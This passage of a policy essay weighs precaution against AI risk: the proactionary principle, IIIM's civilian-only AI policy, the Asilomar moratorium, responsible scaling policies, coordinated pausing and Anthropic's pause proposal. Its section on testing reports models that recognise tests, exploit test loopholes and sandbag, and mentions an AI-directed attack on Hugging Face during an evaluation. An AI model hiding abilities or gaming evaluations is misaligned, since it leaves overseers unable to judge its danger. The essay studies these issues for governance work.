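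The second condition is the hardest to meet. A patient with a disease that AI might cure cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. Supporters of a halt can reply that it would only postpone those gains, whereas extinction would eliminate them. That is a good reply for humanity as a whole, but people who died during the delay would still miss the gains.

Gardiner's rule also supports prevention more than refusal, as long as the prevention works. The rule favours the safe option because that option guarantees a minimum, but one developer's halt guarantees very little if another developer then builds the same system. The worst case is the same catastrophe whether the first developer halts or continues, so maximin favours neither choice.

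*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about the standard cases, and argues that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong. Such a ranking is crude, because a rule that combined a very low standard of evidence with a very mild remedy, such as publishing test results, would be hard to classify as either weak or strong.

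### Counting the cost of restriction

The philosopher Max More, a longtime advocate of using technology to improve human beings, proposed an opposing rule that came out of a 2004 Extropy Institute summit held to criticise the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) calls on decision makers to count losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as direct effects. It puts the burden of proof on those who propose a restriction, gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and considers restrictions only where the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. It also calls on whoever imposes a restriction to set an occasion to reconsider it.

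More is right that a halt has victims, and that they are easy to overlook because nobody can name them. His principle is much weaker on unprecedented dangers. It relies on learning by acting and on compensating for harm or repairing it, which works for most technologies but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to do either. But the principle gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, so a follower of More could support restrictions on a system that threatened a permanent loss of human control. They would need strong evidence, which may not be available in time if the danger is hypothetical.

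Suppose a developer's lowest and highest estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are as far apart as Anthropic's were. The Wingspread wording would probably stop the system, because the developer can't show that the lower estimate is right. More's principle would probably allow it, because nobody can show that the higher one is right. When the evidence is this poor, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, so assigning that burden means choosing whether to err more often by halting safe systems or by building dangerous ones.

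The choice also affects how much evidence companies gather. According to the encyclopedia, Alessandra Arcuri argues that companies have a reason to gather information if they must show that an activity is safe. If it is presumed safe until somebody proves otherwise, they may deliberately avoid learning whether it is dangerous. Many frontier safety frameworks have this problem below the capability threshold, where a developer with weak tests is less likely to discover that it has to stop.

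According to the encyclopedia, the usual idea is that proponents of an activity should prove it safe to some stated standard, though critics often assume they would have to prove it absolutely safe. Arcuri also suggests dividing the burden of proof, so that opponents would have to offer some evidence that serious harm is possible and proponents would have to supply information before they could get approval. This seems more workable for AI than putting the whole burden on either side, since only the developers have most of the relevant information.

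### Hard cases

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still respond to the danger differently. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, chose refusal and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told interviewers he had thought "I can't be part of this anymore". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, seems to have agreed with Coxon about most of the facts but chose caution. He publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He defended the company as trying its best, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far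 exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work.

Coxon also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, so he combined refusal in his own work with support for prevention. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving them up makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interest. But a company can replace a researcher who leaves, and if the company itself stops, its rivals can take its place. Refusal limits only the refuser, so the total risk may stay the same unless the example persuades others or the refuser's skills are very scarce.

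A developer that keeps a finished model for its own staff has refused only to sell it. That can be a sensible precaution against criminals who would misuse the model as customers. It does not reduce the danger of recursive self-improvement, because the company itself would be using the model to build later ones. Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model in this way. A developer that wanted to refuse outright would have to leave the model unused.

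Delaying training by a few weeks is caution, as long as the developer expects to resume. How much caution depends on what work continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while research continued. In the median case, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Requiring a 14-day wait before each new model could assist with AI research, throughout the period of rapid progress, delayed the full automation of that research by about two weeks. These projections are highly uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer slowdown. The difference between them still makes sense, because researchers can use a delay to one training run to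 prepare the next. A short delay may still be worthwhile if engineers use it to repair a particular fault, as OpenAI's pause in August was meant to allow.

Some developers campaign for a slowdown while they continue to train models. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement asks for the ability to brake, not for a stop or a pause. The signatories disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach seemed better than a panicked one. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of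 OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

A developer that campaigns for limits on AI development while still training models isn't necessarily hypocritical. People can vote for a higher tax without paying extra before it becomes law, and a developer can sincerely want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. The comparison weakens if the developer's own work makes the rule more urgent or harder to obtain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes roughly this complaint about Anthropic, arguing that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, the company leads others to join the race as well as to copy the example. A developer that both campaigns and trains is practising caution in its own conduct, whatever it advocates for everyone else. Its advocacy should be judged separately, starting with whether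 it supports rules that would put it at a disadvantage.

The last case is a pause that can end only on a condition nobody can meet. Sunstein quotes Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate committee that the precautionary principle should stop an activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". No amount of evidence can show that about a new technology, and Amodei concedes that developers can never reduce AI's risks to precisely zero. A pause on those terms is therefore a ban, which counts as refusal if one company adopts it and as prevention if a government imposes it on everyone.

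There may be good reasons for a ban, but its supporters should argue for it openly. Anyone who proposes a pause ought to be able to describe what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence. More's demand for a date to reconsider is useful even to people who reject the rest of his principle. Lifland's condition is that developers know "with high confidence" how to build the systems safely. Developers could meet that condition in principle, though Lifland expects it to take many years and does not say how high the confidence must be.

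Prevention also requires power over people who believe they have already met the condition or that it should never have existed. A government can have that power over companies in its own territory, but not over companies in another country. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would want American developers to resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

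## Research institutes that refuse certain work themselves

An institute that refuses certain work has to turn down some projects, money and partners, and keep doing so when it becomes expensive. Most such refusals are categorical prohibitions, and one of the most detailed comes from Iceland.

### The Icelandic policy

The computer scientist Kristinn R. Thórisson started the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a nonprofit at Reykjavik University, in 2009 to bring academic AI research to industry faster. Its partners, as Allan describes in *Master and Servant* (2015), included the prosthetics maker Össur and the Icelandic police, for whom it was developing software for patrolling officers. In its August 2015 newsletter, IIIM (2015) announced an ethics policy that had the unanimous support of its staff and board. The operative clauses are short:

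- Clause 1 sets the institute's aim, which is to advance scientific understanding and apply it for the benefit of humankind.
- Clause 2 rules out any project intended to (a) cause bodily injury or severe emotional distress, (b) invade privacy or violate human rights as the United Nations defines them, (c) serve unlawful activities, or (d) commit or prepare for any act of violence or war.
- Clause 2.1 keeps the institute out of projects, alone or with others, if there is "any reasonable evidence" of those activities.
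- Clause 2.2 refuses military funding, meaning money explicitly intended to further a military agenda or to prepare for war.
- Clause 2.3 rules out partners that military authorities control, or whose operation military money explicitly sponsors, even in part. Civilian institutions that have done military projects fall under a "5-15 rule". IIIM will not work with one if military funds sponsored 15% or more of its projects over the past five years.

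Under the 5-15 rule, a university department that ran 40 projects in five years would be ineligible if six of them had military sponsors, and eligible if five did. Because the rule counts projects rather than money, six small military grants would disqualify the department even if they were worth less in total than a single large one, which would not. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the first half of the clause, which seems to exclude anyone with partial military sponsorship. Robohub's *Icelandic research institute unveils ethical robotics policy* (2015) reported the stricter reading, that any military funding within five years disqualifies a partner.

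IIIM's two main reasons were that military spending, including on automated weapons, was producing the undue force it was supposed to suppress, and that governments were using technology to spy on law-abiding citizens. The institute added that military money had pushed AI research towards hostile uses and could feed an arms race, so some laboratories ought to favour peaceful uses. Thórisson was blunter with Allan, asking why an institute that depends on public money to help industry should spend it on technologies "whose main purpose is to kill".

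The policy is still in force. The current version, IIIM's *A Civilian A.I. Policy*, dates from 6 April 2025. Its numbered clauses are identical to those in the earlier web version, IIIM's *Civilian AI Policy*, and only the preamble has changed. In the new preamble, IIIM concedes that applied research for civilian use has grown greatly, which slightly weakens one of the original reasons for the policy.

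Judged by the seven parts of a promise, the policy is strong on scope. It binds one institute and covers all its current and future activities. Its triggers are a project's purpose, the source of its money and a partner's record. When one of them applies, IIIM stays out of the project altogether and sets no date for reconsidering. A civilian partner can, however, become eligible again as its military projects drop out of the five-year window. The policy makes no exception for competition. But it doesn't name anyone to judge what counts as reasonable evidence, and it provides for no outside check or penalty. In 2015 Thórisson wrote that the details of execution "remain to be fleshed out", and the 2025 version doesn't add those details. The board could also rewrite the policy at any time.

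None of the triggers is a capability threshold. IIIM could build a system of any power if its purpose was peaceful and its funding was civilian. This was deliberate, as Thórisson regarded stories of machines taking over as science fiction and worried about people who would misuse AI. The newsletter that announced the policy also listed the institute's papers on artificial general intelligence. A rule about intended harm would do little to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face incident, in which no human directed the attack.

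### Biologists, boycotters and a pledge

Biologists had organised a much wider refusal four decades earlier. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned in 1971 to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a course Mertz was taking, objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Others continued with DNA that seemed safer. By October 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, had copied frog genes in bacteria.

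On 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join its eleven signatories in putting off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories advised only care with other animal DNA. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that it rested on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

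The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead under containment that matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers on the way out, and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Three kinds of experiment stayed on hold: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make harmful products. The pause ended because scientists had a plan for containing the danger, although they had not shown that the danger was small.

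Berg recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. He led the effort, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology after hundreds of millions of experiments. The pause may have guarded against a danger that didn't exist, but it delayed the field only briefly.

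In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean research university that had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to its projects until the president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Thórisson.

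The boycott became public on 4 April, and the president gave the assurance the next day. Toby Walsh, the organiser, at first thought the assurance left some questions unanswered, according to Crowder (2018). The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, as Conn reports in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018).

The centre stayed open. NDTV reported that it would work on command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. IIIM's clauses would rule out most or all of this work, and an autonomous weapon would need to recognise objects. The president also maintained that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. The boycott therefore won a public promise but may not have stopped any projects.

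Three months later, on 18 July 2018, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched a broader promise about the same weapons, the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*. Signatories call on governments to pass laws against the weapons and, until such laws exist, undertake to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at launch, including Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Nobody inspects the signatories, and the pledge is far narrower than the Icelandic policy because it lets them take military money and build other kinds of weapons.

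### Private research and Google's list

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that now calls for an international halt, continued its research but made the results private by default, to be released only after an explicit decision. Its leaders feared that discoveries meant to make AI safe could also help others build more capable systems. The policy meant that outsiders could neither check the unpublished work nor build on it. In December 2020 the leaders reported that their main line of research had largely failed, so it is hard to know whether the secrecy held back anything dangerous.

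Google had far more money at stake. In spring 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. That June Google published AI principles with a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue:

1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
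2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.
3. Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.
4. Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The list restricted uses rather than customers, and Google said from the start that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. Some years later, Google and Amazon signed cloud computing contracts with the Israeli government and military, which led to new protests by the companies' workers (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, *The implicated scientist*, 2026).

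On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In its new principles, it promises human oversight in line with international law and human rights, and commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. For weapons and surveillance, this replaced a categorical ban with something close to a net-benefit test, which Google applies itself. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, explained the change in a post with James Manyika, another Google executive. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The change did not release Google DeepMind from the pledge, which is separate from Google's principles but covers only one class of weapon.

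### Why some refusals lasted

The biologists and the boycotters intended their refusals to be temporary, so ending them was not a failure. A more useful comparison is between IIIM, which has kept its policy for more than a decade, and Google, which dropped its list after less than seven years.

Refusing military work cost IIIM very little. From 2009 to 2015 it received about $3.1 million from the Icelandic Centre for Research, and companies paid for other projects. Iceland has no standing army to offer it contracts, and an institute of that size was never going to win the "billions of dollars of contracts" that Robohub praised it for rejecting. An American laboratory would find the same policy much harder to afford. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023,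 when it made up 95% of the federal total. Under the 5-15 rule, such a laboratory would also lose any university partners with a large share of military projects.

Size probably matters too. The people at IIIM who held the conviction also ran the institute and bore the consequences, whereas the Google employees who objected to Project Maven could threaten to leave but did not control the company. IIIM also faced no threat like Google's competition in cloud computing from Amazon and Microsoft, which would readily take a contract that Google declined.

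Competition hardly affected the biologists at first, because everyone stopped together, but it was already developing. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming as inventors Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that in the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health, which had issued those rules, paid for most such research and could withhold grants, but it had no similar power over private companies. Berg doubted that another Asilomar would work where economic self-interest and conflicts of values had already taken hold, which implies that the moratorium succeeded partly because it came early.

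These cases are too few to separate the causes. IIIM is small and largely publicly funded, and it has no military competitors. Any one of these might have been enough on its own.

Governments can also add pressure. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* describes draft US rules under which a supplier would have to license its AI system to the government "for any lawful Government purpose". A company could still decline to sell to the government, but if it did sell, it could no longer refuse particular lawful uses, as Google had tried to do with its list.

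### The argument for refusal

Defenders of refusal usually begin with complicity. They argue that it is wrong to contribute knowingly to serious, unjustified harm, and that research done for a weapons programme, or with its money, contributes to the harm the weapons do, so researchers should decline it. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia extend this argument to people with no direct involvement in weapons. They use Michael Rothberg's idea of the "implicated subject", who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it without controlling it. They also reject basic research as an excuse. They cite an analysis of US Department of Defense grant calls from 2007 to 2023, which found that applicants to some basic research calls received credit for building long-term relationships with the department or training students for the defence workforce.

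People who think a country may defend itself will reject the second step, at least for some weapons. IIIM's clause against preparing for war makes no exception for defence.

Dual use is a more awkward problem, because it arises even for those who accept every step of the argument. An arms company can read IIIM's published machine-learning methods as easily as Össur can. If contributing to harm makes a researcher complicit, turning down the money doesn't end the complicity. Thórisson saw this difficulty and, with Brent Britton, wrote the CADIA Clause, which anyone can add to a software licence to forbid military and unethical uses. But the clause relies on copyright, which protects a program's code and not the method behind it, so an engineer who understood the published paper could write a new program. Keeping research secret, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose to do, would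 largely close this gap, though it would defeat IIIM's purpose of spreading research to industry. Refusal still makes a real difference, because it keeps an institute from tailoring its work to an army's needs and training the army's staff, but the difference is smaller than talk of clean hands suggests.

An appeal to integrity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how much harm the refusal prevents. People have convictions that make their lives their own, and they should not have to act against them just because somebody else would do the work anyway. The standard example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's George, a chemist offered a weapons job that a keener rival would otherwise take. Critics reply that this puts the researcher's conscience ahead of the people the technology will affect. If everyone who cares about safety avoids the armed forces, they argue, the armed forces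 will still build AI, but with less careful staff. This objection is much stronger against a specialist who would have a real say in a system's design than against an institute that would have been just one more contractor.

Thórisson argues mainly that people who produce knowledge have a professional duty to help prevent its abuse, much as an architect makes sure that the builders follow the plan. The biologists of 1974 are a good example, because they understood the risk before the public did and raised it against their own interests. But knowing how to build something doesn't give a person the authority to decide what society may have. According to Yi, David Baltimore excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the discussion at the opening session of Asilomar. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss the technology's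 effects on society, but did not. The objection about authority is stronger against scientists who write rules for everybody than against an institute that declines a contract, since the public can still hire someone else. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also point out that students and junior researchers, especially those from abroad, risk more by refusing work than tenured professors do.

The last argument is that a refusal can change what other people do, because giving something up shows that a warning is sincere. Robohub understood IIIM to be trying to mobilise other laboratories. A few weeks after the announcement, Thórisson told Allan that people who had already thought about the issue were overwhelmingly positive and that the rest of the field had barely responded. Ten years later IIIM still believed that its policy might be unique in the world, which would mean that no other laboratory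 had adopted one like it.

KAIST answered the boycott within a day because the signatories were withholding something it wanted and asking for something it could easily give. Mertz's decision to drop one experiment also had a wide effect, because the worries behind it led to the first conference on the hazards and eventually to the moratorium. IIIM had no such leverage, and a refusal that requires little sacrifice gives others little evidence of how serious the danger is. A reversal can also set a bad example. Any company that was considering a list like Google's now knows that Google abandoned its own and gave competition as a reason.

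## Research institutes that propose conditional pauses

Unlike the Icelandic policy, which is based on a project's purpose and funding source, the promises other institutes have proposed are based on what a system can do. Under these promises, a developer keeps building and has to stop only if a model becomes dangerous before the developer can handle it safely.

*Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by METR (then called ARC Evals), was an early proposal for conditional pauses. It proposed that each developer state what level of AI ability it could handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. A good policy would also explain how the developer would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its commitments.

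Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea, then generalised it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He wanted companies to adopt such promises voluntarily at first and find out which were practical, so that regulators could later enforce them. He thought this might take as little as two years.

If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. People who expect dangerous models soon can expect the promise to produce safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is remote or imaginary can accept the promise because it requires little beyond testing until a model reaches the threshold. After some readers complained, METR clarified that it did not consider these policies a substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if anyone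 could reliably achieve one.

### A weapons threshold, from test to release

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give the novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky doesn't specify how much damage counts as a catastrophe, but mentions COVID-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

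In the ideal test, researchers would give one group of novices the model and another group only search engines and textbooks, then compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Researchers can get closer by having volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and answer volunteers' questions by chat. Testers can then use the transcripts to find where novices get stuck and turn those points into questions for real models.

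In 2024 most developers used much cheaper tests, such as a set of questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably couldn't guide anyone through making a weapon, so a low score gives some assurance that the model is safe. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

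Models also improve between tests, so a developer has to leave a buffer and act when a model nears the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, as Karnofsky quotes it, required a test each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, and the developer designs its tests to flag models from 1 unit. A model tested at just under 1 unit would pass, and the next test would come at just under 4 units, before the model became dangerous. This works only if the developer has estimated the buffer correctly.

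Once the alarm is triggered, the developer needs two safeguards. The first must reliably prevent even determined users from getting weapons advice from the model. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, so the developer could not publish them either. To check the first safeguard, a red team acts as the attacker and tries to get the advice, and the safeguard is adequate only if the team fails.

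Under Karnofsky's proposal, a developer missing either safeguard must not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. METR's remedy depends on which safeguard is missing. It says a developer that can't prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even internally, while one that can't prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with the same ability until its security improves.

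The pause ends when the safeguards work. The model still has dangerous knowledge, but customers can use its related medical knowledge without getting help with weapons. A developer can meet this condition in principle, though this could take a very long time for some abilities. METR suggests that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research, because adequate protection might depend on major advances in basic science.

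Both proposals include an escape clause in case less careful developers continue. To use METR's, a developer must first exhaust other ways of reducing the danger, and then make the embarrassing admission to its employees, its board and the government that its own work is no longer safe.

### Coordinated pausing

If one company's model turns out to be dangerous, its rivals may be training similar ones. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in which, when one developer's model fails a test, the other developers pause too.

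1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure, either directly, from a public announcement or through a third party. They pause the same activities for their own similar models.
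4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use. Other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

The third step is the most demanding for developers, because a company has to stop even if its own model has not failed any test. When OpenAI found that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI's policy applied only to OpenAI. Under the coordinated scheme, every participating rival with a similar model would also have had to stop.

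Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers publish the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
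| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, though it is the easiest to start. They think the mutual auditor version comes close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is feasible, and that the law should eventually require developers to pause. Only the legal version gives a democratic government a part in the decision. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

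The institutes acknowledge obstacles and stress competition law the most. US and EU law prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and an agreement among rivals to stop work might do that. US courts may not accept the defence that the agreement served the public. Developers could reduce the legal risk by making their promises separately, or by letting an auditor pass information between them so that they never discuss a pause with each other. Governments could also grant an exemption, as the United States did for some cooperation between companies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

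Other problems concern cheating. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a trailing company might do so to catch up. Developers might train models to pass the tests, or release a model that differs from the one the auditor examined, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A company could also break its contract and pay the penalty if stopping would cost more.

Even if developers honor a pause, AI abilities could jump when large-scale training resumes, because engineers may have kept improving their methods on smaller models. Some safety research adds to this risk, since methods that make models better behaved can also make them more capable. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, though that would presumably slow the safety work too.

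They thought fears that a pause would let China catch up were exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason has become less convincing, since Bengio and colleagues report that by 2024 Chinese developers were producing almost a quarter of the world's notable AI models.

The scheme's most serious gap is that Alaga and Schuett deliberately leave undefined what result counts as failing a test and which models count as similar. Without those definitions, the scheme does not establish when a pause should begin. A rival could avoid almost any pause by arguing that its model had a different design, and an auditor would have no agreed measure for assessing that claim.

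### How far if-then commitments have spread

Developers took up the individual version quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025.

The "then" in a company's if-then commitment is often much milder than a pause. The start-up Magic says it will either add safeguards or halt development if a model crosses its thresholds. At Microsoft, a high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigations. The highest of NVIDIA's five risk scores requires a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own ethics committee. The South Korean company Naver won't deploy a high-risk system, but the summary of its policy doesn't mention stopping development.

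These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Karnofsky had proposed roughly this a year earlier, except that the companies had safeguards to add and so did not need to delay.

Beyond such cases, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well the frameworks reduce risk. Outside checks on whether companies comply are rare, and no standard audit exists. One study found that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary promises much better than others. Most frameworks also don't cover some harms, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Karnofsky had conceded that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small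 incidents.

### The Anthropic Institute's call for an option to pause

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a conditional pause in *When AI builds itself*. Hemmadi (2026), in *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development*, describes the institute as the company's in-house think-tank. Jack Clark, one of the essay's two authors, co-founded Anthropic.

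Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the institute, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. They argued that full recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready for it. They wrote that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily ..." so that society and alignment research could keep up.

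The proposed pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro considered this to be much harder than past arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but did not propose answers.

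The independent institutes ask more of developers than Anthropic has offered. METR wants a developer to pause when its own protections fall short, and Alaga and Schuett want it to pause when its own model or a similar one fails a test. Anthropic wrote only that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An expectation is weaker than a commitment, and this one depends on what rivals do, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is. If every developer adopted the same wording, they could all continue development while waiting for one another to pause.

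The essay addresses how developers in different countries could check on each other, a problem that the earlier proposals mostly left for later. Anthropic promised to research this and to bring policymakers and other companies together. But a company risks little by endorsing a pause that nobody can yet arrange. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* pointed out that earlier in the year Anthropic had loosened its own promise to halt, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

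### Four assumptions behind a conditional pause

A promise to pause AI development under certain conditions works only if tests can reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm, developers can set thresholds in advance, safeguards can be ready in time, and developers will admit when a model has reached a threshold. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on all four points.

#### Measuring dangerous abilities before they do harm

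One objection is that tests miss dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models have also done worse on tests than they could have, a behaviour known as sandbagging. A red team that finds nothing may have had too little time or access. METR itself warned in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

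Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. Alaga and Schuett compared some tests to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a microbe more dangerous to study it. They worried about what would happen if an irresponsible organisation ran these tests. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of this kind.

If-then commitments don't require exact tests, because a developer can add safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out a danger, as several companies did in 2025. This works well when testers know they are uncertain. It works much less well when a model hides its ability, because the result looks like an ordinary pass and gives testers no reason for doubt. Testers can make hiding harder by fine-tuning the model to do its best at dangerous tasks, but they can't show that they have found everything it can do.

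Tests are most reliable for weak models, which fail even easy questions. They become less informative as models improve, which is when a trigger for a pause matters most.

#### Fixing thresholds in advance

A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger may remain uncertain about that danger for a long time. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

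He concluded that it had been a mistake to expect a single line that models would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He calls the gap between those two points a grey zone, and it may be very wide. One reviewer of *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, who was otherwise enthusiastic about such policies, wrote that nobody knows how to draft one that is predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

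Thresholds that are easy to measure can go out of date. Some rules take effect when training uses more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers.

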